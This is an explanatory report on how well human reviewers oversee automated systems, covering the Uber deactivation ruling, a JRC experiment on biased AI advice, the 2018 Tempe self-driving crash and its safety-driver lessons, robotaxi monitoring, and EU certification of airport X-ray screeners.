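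The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind solely automated decisions of this kind. Uber argued that its decisions were not solely automated because employees reviewed what the algorithms had decided, and the lower court agreed. According to Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers, the appeal court overturned that finding and held that, on the facts, the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the decisions counted as solely automated.

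Uber needed to show that its reviewers had made a difference, but its account of their role did not persuade the court. The reviewers had no personal contact with the drivers, and a review without it can add little to the software's decision. Suppose the software flags a driver for taking strange routes when the real cause is a faulty phone. The driver could explain this in a minute, but a reviewer who sees only the flag and the route data has little reason to doubt the software. To defend its reviewers, a company would need records of who they were, what they saw, how long they spent on a case and how often they overturned the algorithm.

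Three of the four drivers in the deactivation case won on their requests for information. For the fourth, BDK Advokati notes, the court was not satisfied that Uber had wrongly refused. Uber failed to argue that a complete refusal was necessary and proportionate to protect its trade secrets. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had not complied with the order and, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023), ordered it to pay the drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

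The court ruled on the reviewers' role, not the quality of their judgment. It did not establish how many of Uber's fraud findings were wrong or how many errors the reviewers missed. A reviewer with full authority and good qualifications could satisfy the legal test and still approve bad decisions.

### What 1,411 professionals did with the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test what reviewers do when they are free to disagree. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

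The team recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". As a stand-in for job performance, each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also played a game in which a lender's 100 points grew to 300 and the applicant chose how many to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score, while the "generic" models also used gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

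The professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic one. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if they chose well.

They largely disregarded the advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and tossing a coin would have given 50%. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, although the researchers had predicted that they would be. The full report, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, also compares the applicants whom participants chose with those whom the AI recommended:

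| Average result per applicant | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid by the applicant chosen | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by the applicant recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: correct sums by the applicant chosen | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums by the applicant recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and the AI's advice did not improve their choices. The AI's lead over them may be overstated, because the researchers trained and validated the models on the same 528 people and kept no separate test set. The task was also artificial, and a recruiter's experience may be of little use in guessing who is quick at arithmetic.

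Gaudeul and colleagues found that a discriminatory AI influenced even participants who ignored most of its advice. Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, they became less likely to choose Italians. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans.

The evidence on how the generic AI affected gender discrimination is less clear. The conference paper concludes that the AI turned discrimination against men into discrimination against women. The full report's summary reaches the same conclusion, but its detailed results describe a smaller advantage for women overall and a reversal among male participants. The finding about Italians is firmer because both the paper and the report support it.

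### The reviewer's own bias

Before choosing, participants stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and these preferences predicted whom they later chose, with or without AI. A fair recommendation therefore did not guarantee a fair decision, because reviewers could override it in favour of someone they liked better.

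The researchers also tested whether accurate, unbiased advice might help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a manager prefers men but will hire a woman if she is at least two points better. A woman who would score 7 is competing with a man who would score 6. With an accurate AI, the manager sees a gap of one point and hires the man. Without it, the manager has to guess, and if he guesses 8 for the woman and 5 for the man, he hires the woman. The data did not support this concern, since participants' preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

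Participants had little insight into how fair the AI was or how much it influenced them. Despite the explicit warning, those given the generic AI rated it no less fair than other participants rated the fair AI. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than other participants to have followed it. Employers will therefore learn very little about whether reviewers think critically about the software's advice by asking them in a survey.

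### What the reviewers said afterwards

The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment, too few to estimate how common any view is. Asked about conflicts between fairness and their employer's interests, interviewees tended to side with the employer. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one said. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way of preventing discrimination, particularly by AI systems. Training reviewers to recognise biased recommendations may achieve little if they believe their employer wants them to accept those recommendations.

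Interviewees also complained that they received no feedback on whether their decisions or the AI's were correct, and they asked for guidance on when to override the AI. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that reviewers be able to override it but does not specify when they should.

Many participants believed that they were better than the AI at judging a whole person, including how one characteristic affects the meaning of another. They may have misunderstood the software, because its explanations showed a separate plus or minus for each characteristic. Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that this made the model look as if it only added the characteristics up, when it could also combine them. The explanations were meant to help participants understand the AI, but they probably gave some of them a false reason to feel superior to it.

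The interviewees had a better point when they asked for missing information, such as a CV or the reason somebody had applied. A reviewer who has facts the model lacks can add something, but participants in the experiment saw only the model's inputs. The results are therefore most relevant to reviewers who look at a score and a few fields on a screen, and less so to a loan officer who has met the customer.

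### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human review can do harm. His paper *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and found two flaws. The first is that, as the evidence suggests, people cannot provide the oversight that the policies require. The second is that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial systems. An agency criticised over an unreliable tool can promise that an official will check every result. The tool then goes into use with its faults uncorrected, and when it harms somebody, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

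Working conditions make this worse. In *Green*, Hindi (2025) says he told the Financial Times that human overseers often have to review many cases on a tight schedule.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for the decision and produce empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. It would then have to open that case to public review, and could go ahead only with democratic approval.

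Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the AI Act, also connects human oversight with fairness, understood as accountability and empathy. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want a named official to answer for the decision and listen to an explanation, even if that official is no more accurate than the software. A legal duty of oversight can also expose a bad system instead of legitimising it. The Uber drivers won their information because the legal test was whether human involvement was real, and the court did not simply accept the company's claim that it was.

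Having people decide without AI may be no better than having them review its decisions. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people deciding without AI were also biased, and chose no better than chance. The experiment does not show that reviewers cannot do the work, since the participants had no training in spotting discrimination and received no feedback.

This reply is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it doesn't answer Green's main complaint. An official cannot be meaningfully accountable if she has forty files to review in a morning and never speaks to the people in them. If an agency cites her as its protection against errors, it is making a factual claim, and Green is right to demand evidence for it. The agency could gather that evidence without delaying every system for years, by running a trial on past cases with known mistakes before the system affects anyone.

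### What an accuracy test leaves out

Such a trial would work well for factual mistakes, such as an income entered with a missing zero, but badly for discrimination. In the lending experiment, following the generic AI would have earned about 120 points per loan, compared with 115 for the fair AI. A reviewer who accepted every discriminatory recommendation would therefore score highest on a test that measured only repayment. Reviewers must be able to reject a reason that predicts well but that the employer has no right to use.

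The reviewer must also recognise when a model relies indirectly on a characteristic such as nationality. Removing nationality from the model does not remove its influence if the model still uses an address that largely reveals it. The reviewer has to ask what the address contributes to the prediction, and whether the employer could defend that to the applicant.

A recruiter's own decisions also need scrutiny, and checking them one at a time isn't enough. Suppose she chooses between a German and an Italian applicant in twenty close cases and picks the German in sixteen. She may have a defensible reason for each choice, and only the total suggests a problem. Her employer could show her that total, or give her the same file twice, some weeks apart, with only the nationality changed. Neither check requires knowing which applicant would have done the job better.

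Finally, the reviewer must be able to deal with the person affected. If a driver disputes a fraud finding, the reviewer must explain the evidence in terms he can answer, listen to his explanation (a faulty phone, for example), work out whether it could be true, and restore his account if it is.

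## Safety drivers in self-driving test vehicles

A safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving test car and takes over when its software fails. She may have two or three seconds to act, whereas a loan officer can set a difficult file aside until the next morning. The driver is "on the loop", meaning that the car keeps going unless she intervenes.

The best-documented failure of this arrangement happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's sensor data and video of both the road and the operator, and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

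### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. The software had been in control for about 19 minutes and was driving at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
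| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle; still predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency but holds back braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
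| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software had tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without recognising that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operator training, however, included motorised dummies that stepped out in this way, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians.

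Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that the software would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when the wait began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

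That left the operator as the main safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes or so she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no such activity.

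The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking or steering, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Investigators who visited at the same hour found that the streetlights lit her path adequately, although the road looks almost black in some of the video.

### A trained operator whom nobody watched

The operator had completed three weeks of training and passed Uber's checks. She had driven the same route 73 times in automated mode and received an award for her work in the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

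When the operator started training, Uber put two people in each car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. It had installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler, and it told investigators that having one person per car let it run more test cars. The remaining operator now occasionally had to look away from the road to tag events. She had also lost a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or objected to her using a phone.

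Uber banned phones and had a camera pointing at the operator. Managers checked the recordings infrequently, usually after somebody had reported a possible violation, and Uber couldn't document how often they did so. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. Nobody can know how many others went undetected, but Uber had enough evidence to see that the problem wasn't limited to one careless employee. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

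The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also faulted Uber for inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective supervision of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against their complacency, and traced all three failures to a poor safety culture. Other factors it cited were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transportation department.

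Watching television at the wheel can be both deliberate and a result of complacency. The operator put the phone in place before she set off, so her attention did not simply drift. But someone who has ridden the same loop dozens of times while the software worked has learned that she can usually look away without consequence, and a ban that managers seldom enforce does little to change that expectation.

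After the crash, Uber returned to two people per car. It installed a camera system that, when the driver looks away for several seconds, sounds a chime and sends a report to the driver's supervisor. It also introduced annual recertification.

Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* (2023). The plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

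### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of an automated system can serve a similar function by protecting the technology's reputation. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the moral and legal blame, though she had limited control over what happened.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, developed the idea from older accidents. In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. News coverage blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, and the substitute gave operators false information. In the Air France crash of 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who stalled the aircraft. Elish points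 out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, so if the handover then goes badly, the failure can only be counted as the pilot's.

Elish distinguishes the crumple zone from scapegoating because it comes from how designers and regulators divide the work, whereas anyone can be made a scapegoat. She does not expect operators to take the blame after every accident. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and the press learned of the accidents only after months of inquiry had established the fault. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident becomes public immediately and a person was visibly at the controls.

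The Tempe crash met both conditions. Within days, television channels were replaying the video of the operator looking down, and the local police chief had said Uber was probably not at fault. Uber faced no criminal charges, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023), while the court ordered Vasquez to pay restitution to the victims.

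Still, the case only partly fits the concept. Elish wrote when only the NTSB's preliminary report was out, and it was still uncertain whether the operator had been looking at a phone or at the test equipment. The final report established that her brake and steering wheel worked, that she could have seen Herzberg, and that she probably had time to act. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had causal power and could have gained the necessary knowledge by looking up. She lacked self-control, but that was partly her own doing, so it's hard to call her blameless.

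The concept is more persuasive as an account of who escaped blame. Uber removed the second operator, disabled the Volvo's braking, delayed its own software's braking and rarely reviewed its camera footage. Herzberg might have lived if Uber had made any one of these decisions differently. Yet the criminal case ended with the conviction of Vasquez, who had the least say in the design. That result can seem lopsided even to someone who holds her responsible for using her phone.

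The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* measured what operators themselves feel, rather than how much outsiders blame them. Its 274 participants watched ten short flights by an autonomous delivery drone. In each flight, a sound signalled a critical situation, and ten seconds later six possible actions appeared. Depending on the group, decision support left participants six, four, two or one of these to choose from. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

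Participants with one available action felt less responsible than the others, while those who still had a choice between two felt about as responsible as those with six. Narrowing the options improved accuracy only when it left a single action, which was always correct. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups.

A company could conclude from this experiment that giving operators two buttons is enough to make them feel responsible, even if neither button would help. The researchers warn against such pseudo-choices. The researchers questioned only the overseers, so the experiment does not show whom a jury or newspaper readers would blame. A sound also announced every emergency, so the experiment did not test whether operators would notice one on their own, which the Tempe operator failed to do.

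### The industry's five stages

In November 2019, the month the NTSB adopted its report, the car industry published its own voluntary guidance on safety drivers through the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a programme of an affiliate of the engineering society SAE. AVSC (2019) describes five stages, from hiring to periodic retesting, for people who supervise test cars on public roads from inside the vehicle.

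| Stage | What the company tests | Who decides | Numerical pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Basic driving, attitude, driving and criminal records, drug use | The company; a third party runs the drug test | None for driving or attitude; at least 3 years' driving experience |
| Basic driver training | Written exam; driving on a closed course or road | An experienced instructor attends the driving test | None |
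| Training on the automated system | Written test; assessment on a closed course | The company | None |
| First public-road driving | Supervision of the system in increasingly complex traffic | Experienced personnel | None |
| Periodic re-evaluation | Knowledge of the current hardware and software; basic and defensive driving | An experienced trainer supervises the driving | None; no fixed interval |

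When selecting drivers, the company should use interviews and questionnaires to look for a "safety mindset", meaning that the candidate likes new technology but expects it to fail. This is sensible, since a driver who trusts the car will look away sooner. But candidates can guess the right answers, and the trust that leads drivers to look away develops later, over weeks in which nothing goes wrong.

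Basic training covers ordinary driving before trainees use the automated system. They learn stopping distances, evasive manoeuvres, and how to recognise that their attention is slipping. They must pass a written exam and a practical exam before they move on.

The third stage is the most relevant to oversight. Trainees study the sensors and their weaknesses, then watch the car handle scripted situations whose outcome the trainers already know. The next step is fault injection, a physical version of seeded errors. Trainers create situations the system cannot handle or run it in a degraded state, and the trainee has to step in. AVSC rules out fault injection on public roads, for the same reason that AESIA confines forced errors to test environments. AVSC also recommends frequent, random exercises that test trainees' responses and make them more aware of their own attention.

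On public roads, a trainee may begin as a passenger or as the second crew member. Experienced staff then check the trainee's skills in increasingly difficult conditions. Without a scoring guide, two experienced trainers could judge the same drive differently, and the practice includes no way to check whether they do.

Periodic re-evaluation checks that the driver knows the current version of the system and has not forgotten her earlier training. Refresher training lets her practise manoeuvres she rarely needs on the road. AVSC also calls for briefings, at least daily, on software updates and known limitations. These briefings are among the more useful parts of the practice, because a driver who learned last month's weaknesses may be watching for the wrong ones.

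The missing pass marks are a weakness because "must pass" has no fixed meaning if each company writes its own exam and sets its own threshold. A company short of drivers has a reason to set a low threshold. AVSC's defence is that companies should tailor their programmes to their own systems and roads. That explains why one reaction time could not suit every car, but it doesn't explain why companies don't have to publish the figure they use.

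The Tempe case suggests a more serious limit. Uber had a written test, a driving test, closed-course exercises with pedestrians and a mentor who gave final approval. Its operator would probably have passed most of AVSC's examinations too. The measures that might have stopped her are in a separate part of the practice, on conduct during trips. AVSC bans personal devices for the driver, recommends a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving as a baseline, and advises companies to monitor drivers' alertness and gaze, and to review the recordings periodically if the monitoring gives no live warnings. It also recommends at least two people in the car, but only during early testing. A company can therefore remove the second person as the software improves, which is when, according to AVSC, staying vigilant becomes harder.

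Britain has a counterpart in PAS 1884:2021, the British Standards Institution's guide to safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling. The institution can produce a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. "Safety operator" is a broader term than AVSC's "in-vehicle fallback test driver", because in British trials the responsible person may also be outside the vehicle. As a guide, PAS 1884 gives recommendations rather than requirements, so any score in it could only be advisory. As with AVSC's practice, the organisation running the trial is responsible for deciding who is ready.

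### When to start the clock

A pass mark for a safety driver would probably include a time limit, and that is harder to define than it sounds. Takeover time usually means the time between the system's request that a person take control and the person's first steering or braking input. Intervention time is more general and can start when the hazard becomes visible, whether or not the system has noticed it. The NTSB data show how much depends on the starting point:

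| Clock starts when | Seconds until the operator turned the wheel |
|---|---|
| The software first detects Herzberg | 5.6 |
| The car leaves a curve and the road ahead straightens | 3.9 |
| The software recognises an emergency | 1.2 |
| The operator looks up | About 1 |
| The alert sounds | 0.2 |

The operator responded extremely quickly after the alert, but she had already seen Herzberg, so the alert probably had little to do with her response. A log that recorded only takeover times would therefore show this failed intervention as one of the quickest.

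For an unannounced hazard, the fairest starting point for timing a driver's response is when an attentive driver could reasonably have seen it. The NTSB considered the software's first detection too early, because drivers in a curve tend not to look beyond their own lane. It judged that Herzberg came within a driver's normal field of view at the end of the curve, when the car was 243 feet from the point of impact.

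The time limit then depends on the car's brakes. At 44 mph a car covers about 65 feet a second, and under the hard braking that police measured at the site, the Volvo would have needed roughly 70 feet to stop. At that speed, the driver would have had the remaining 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds, to notice Herzberg and start braking. The NTSB gave a limit of 1.9 seconds, apparently by subtracting the time the car takes to stop from the time left before impact. This figure is cautious because a car covers less ground each second as it brakes. A driver who needs 2.3 seconds would meet the 2.7-second limit but not the NTSB's, so test designers have to state how they calculated their limit.

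Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. An operator who follows that rule must watch the software make a mistake and wait to see whether it matters, which uses up some of the two or three seconds she has to respond. A test should therefore give operators the same instructions they follow on the road. It should also count unnecessary takeovers, because otherwise a driver could do well by taking over at any hint of a hazard.

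### Why expected events flatter the operator

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Her phone was streaming the show at the time. This was in effect a takeover test, and an examiner who saw only this event would have recorded a prompt response without learning whether she was watching the road.

In most takeover tests, the driver knows that something will happen, often within minutes, and a sound may announce it, so she keeps her eyes on the road and her hands near the wheel. The test measures how fast she reacts when she is already paying attention. On the road, the delay also includes the time she takes to start paying attention, which can be much longer than her reaction time. During a three-second glance at a phone, a car at 44 mph travels nearly 200 feet.

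A better test would put the hazard late in a long, uneventful drive on a closed course, with no alert. Some drives would contain no hazard, so that drivers could not just wait for one. AVSC's fault-injection exercises could take this form, but the practice does not require it. The obvious objection is that such tests take too much time. If each driver needs two quiet hours before a single event, a company gets one data point from a morning's work, and one success is weak evidence that the driver will handle the next hazard.

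Camera data can fill part of the gap, because it shows where the driver is looking during every minute of ordinary driving. It can't show whether a bored driver staring at the road is taking it in, but it can show when a driver is looking at her lap and so won't see a pedestrian. Uber had recordings of its operators' behaviour long before the crash, and could have reviewed a random hour from each operator every week without any new equipment.

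### Robotaxis: monitors and remote assistants

Robotaxi companies have moved the operator away from the steering wheel. When Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put an employee it called a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. The monitor can watch the road and call for the car to stop, but has no steering wheel or pedals in front of her. A test of her readiness should therefore measure whether she recognises danger early enough for a stop to help, rather than how well she steers to avoid it.

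Waymo carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat and relies on remote assistants. According to the company, a car in a confusing situation, such as a possible road closure, sends an assistant a question along with views from its cameras. The assistant answers or suggests a path, while the software keeps driving and can reject the suggestion. The assistant has to quickly understand an unfamiliar scene on a screen and give an answer that will still be safe when it reaches the car.

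An assistant who responds when the car calls for help is spared the long, uneventful watch at which the Tempe operator failed. But this arrangement relies on the car to detect that it needs help, an assumption the EDPS warns against. Uber's software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so nothing would have triggered a call before then. Even thorough testing of the assistants would not show how often a car fails to call them.

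Rules on the qualifications of remote staff are limited. California's 2018 regulations on testing without a driver on board required companies to train their remote operators and certify that each had completed sufficient training and held the right class of driving licence, but each company judged for itself what training was sufficient. Where remote assistants work has since become a political question too. In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer told a US Senate committee that some of the company's assistants are in the Philippines.

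After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that federal regulators require a safety report from every company testing self-driving cars on public roads, and check whether each plan included adequate monitoring of the operator's attention. It also asked Arizona to require a plan for managing inattentive operators and to have experts review it before granting a permit. Under both recommendations, outsiders would examine the company's arrangements before road testing but would not test the operators.

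## Airport X-ray screeners: certification and fictional threats

A public authority certifies every airport X-ray screener in the European Union. Many airports then keep testing screeners on the job by inserting fictional weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags.

Much of the evidence on airport screeners predates current AI. Traditionally, a machine produces an image of a bag and the screener alone decides whether it contains a weapon. Screeners in this role are searching rather than overseeing a system, so their detection rate is the share of threats they find, not the share of a system's errors they catch. The task still resembles oversight because they look for rare threats among many harmless bags. Screeners now increasingly work with software that also raises alarms.

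### How threat image projection works

Real bombs are so rare that an airport could wait decades to learn whether a screener would notice one. Threat image projection (TIP) supplies fictional ones. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), describe how it works for cabin bags:

1. The airport keeps a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items, with each item recorded from several angles.
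2. As passengers' bags go through the machine, the system picks 1% to 4% of them and projects an item from the library into each image, at a random position. Nothing tells the screener that this has happened.
3. The screener inspects the image and presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item.
4. The system tells her whether a fictional item was present. If she cleared a bag that contained one, it tells her that she missed it.
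5. After a fictional item, she inspects the same bag again without it, since the bag may also contain a real weapon. If she pressed the button and there was no fictional item, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.
6. The system records a hit or a miss under her personal login.

The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about people who monitor radar or inspect industrial goods.

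A variant shows the screener a complete stored image of a bag with a weapon inside. This works only where she can't see the real bags, because otherwise she would notice that the image didn't match any of them. Its advantage is that staff can check each image beforehand and remove the unrealistic ones. They can also insert stored images of harmless bags and count how often she rejects them.

Projecting fictional threats into X-ray images of real bags doesn't show how many false alarms screeners raise, because a screener who presses the button when no fictional item is present may have correctly found a real prohibited item, such as a bottle of water over the liquid limit. The system Buser and colleagues studied reported only the total number of these rejections, without separating correct ones from false alarms, so it could measure screeners' detection rates but not their false-alarm rates.

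### What the European rules require

The rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015). New provisions on certification, from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025), have applied since 1 January 2026. For people who operate X-ray or explosive detection equipment, the main requirements are now:

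| When | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Before certification | Training in theory, in practice and on the job |
| At certification | A theory test or panel interview, a practical test and a standardised image interpretation test |
| Every six months | Image recognition training and testing, and an evaluation of the individual's performance |
| At least every three years | Theory and image tests again, plus a practical test or an evaluation of performance at work |

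The image test must include pictures of varying difficulty and cover every category of prohibited item relevant to the job. A screener who doesn't complete recertification within a reasonable time, normally three months at most, loses her authorisation.

The European Commission (2023) lets airports choose between two kinds of six-monthly training. Screeners can spend at least six hours in a classroom or at a computer, usually with a library of at least 1,000 images of 250 different threat items. Or they can train on the job with TIP, if the library holds at least 6,000 images of 1,500 items and they work with the equipment for at least a third of their hours. The 2025 amendment added that classroom and computer training should preferably be spread evenly over the six months. Otherwise, a screener could do all six hours in the first week of January and the next six at the end of December.

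Each evaluation must go to the screener and guide her further training. If she finds guns but misses knives, her next sessions should contain more knives.

The rules also require any institute that certifies screeners for the authority to be fully independent of the companies that employ them and the instructors who train them. The authority may let a certified instructor run the practical test, but it must approve the content, evaluate the results and check the instructor's work regularly. AVSC's scheme for safety drivers does not separate the examiner from the employer in this way.

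Like AVSC, the published rules give no pass mark. Certification confirms that a person can do the job "to an acceptable level", and each country standardises its own process. Buser and colleagues report that the EU prescribes extra training for screeners whose TIP results fall below a threshold, but the public text does not give that threshold. Some of the detailed rules are in a separate decision that the Commission does not publish because it contains sensitive security information. Secrecy is easier to defend here than in self-driving tests, since a published miss rate could help someone plan an attack, but it also means that passengers cannot check the standard for themselves.

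### The X-Ray Competency Assessment Test

*Assessing X-ray image interpretation competency of airport security screeners* (Schwaninger and Koller, 2006) introduced the X-Ray Competency Assessment Test (X-Ray CAT), which authorities can use for certification. It measures how well people detect guns, knives, improvised explosive devices and other prohibited items in X-ray images of passenger bags.

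A threat can be hard to find because of how it appears in the image. A pistol is easy to recognise from the side but much harder end-on. Other objects may overlap it, and the bag may be cluttered. CASRA, a Zurich research centre that offers the X-Ray CAT, systematically varies all three features (rotation, superposition and bag complexity) in a related test for job applicants, the X-Ray Object Recognition Test (CASRA, 2019). That test uses only grayscale images of familiar items such as guns and knives, so applicants need good visual ability but no training. A working screener also needs knowledge, because she may see every object in a bag clearly and still not know that a particular arrangement of wires and putty is a bomb.

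A certification test must be reliable, which means it ranks people consistently. CASRA's *Competency assessment test for X-ray screeners* (2019) reports a Cronbach's alpha above 0.85 for the X-Ray CAT. Alpha approaches 1 when people who do well on some items also tend to do well on the others. A high alpha doesn't show that a test is valid, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure. A vocabulary quiz could have an equally high alpha and be useless for choosing screeners. *Assessment of X-ray image interpretation competency of aviation security screeners* (Steiner-Koller, Bolfing and Schwaninger, 2009) therefore treats reliability, validity and standardisation as separate requirements. Researchers gave the applicants' test to 453 screeners and 453 novices, and judged it valid after checking whether scores matched related measures and outside criteria and differed from unrelated measures.

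Training appears to raise scores on the X-Ray CAT considerably. Over four years, 5,717 screeners took the test annually and trained in between with X-Ray Tutor, software that becomes harder as the trainee improves. Their detection improved strongly, both when researchers compared different screeners and when they followed the same ones over time. Some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the test, and the screeners who trained most may also have been the most motivated. Even so, training on images has produced better results here than the inconsistent ones Sterz and colleagues found for training overseers in general. X-ray screening has the advantage that a trainer always knows the right answer and can give it immediately.

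Adrian Schwaninger helped create the X-Ray CAT, is affiliated with CASRA, and co-wrote much of the research on the test and TIP, so researchers with no stake in the products have reason to replicate the main findings.

### Why rare threats are easy to miss

A screener with an excellent test score may do worse at the checkpoint because threats are rarer there. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this prevalence effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in laboratory studies with untrained people, miss rates can reach 40% or more when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. Later experiments with US transportation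 security officers and radiologists found the effect in trained people too.

When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they also become more reluctant to report a target, so both their detection rate and their false-alarm rate fall. Part of the cause may be motor habit, since someone who has pressed "clear" many times in a row can press it again before she has finished looking.

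A test that contains many seeded threats is therefore likely to overstate how well a screener detects them at the checkpoint. Suppose half the images in a test contain a weapon and a screener misses 5% of them. If her misses rose four-fold at the checkpoint, as they did in the laboratory, she would miss 20%. The increase may not be exactly four-fold for a trained screener, but the direction is clear, and an airport that promised a 95% detection rate based on the test would probably be wrong. The test would also overstate her false-alarm rate, because she would be quicker to suspect a bag during the test than at the checkpoint. Such a test can still be useful for comparing screeners who all take it under the same conditions.

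Threat image projection (TIP) has an advantage over a separate examination because it raises the share of threats in the screener's ordinary work. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9% of bags, or about one in 34, contained a fictional item. A screener who can't tell fictional threats from real ones has to search every bag as though threats turned up every few minutes, so TIP may improve detection as well as measure it.

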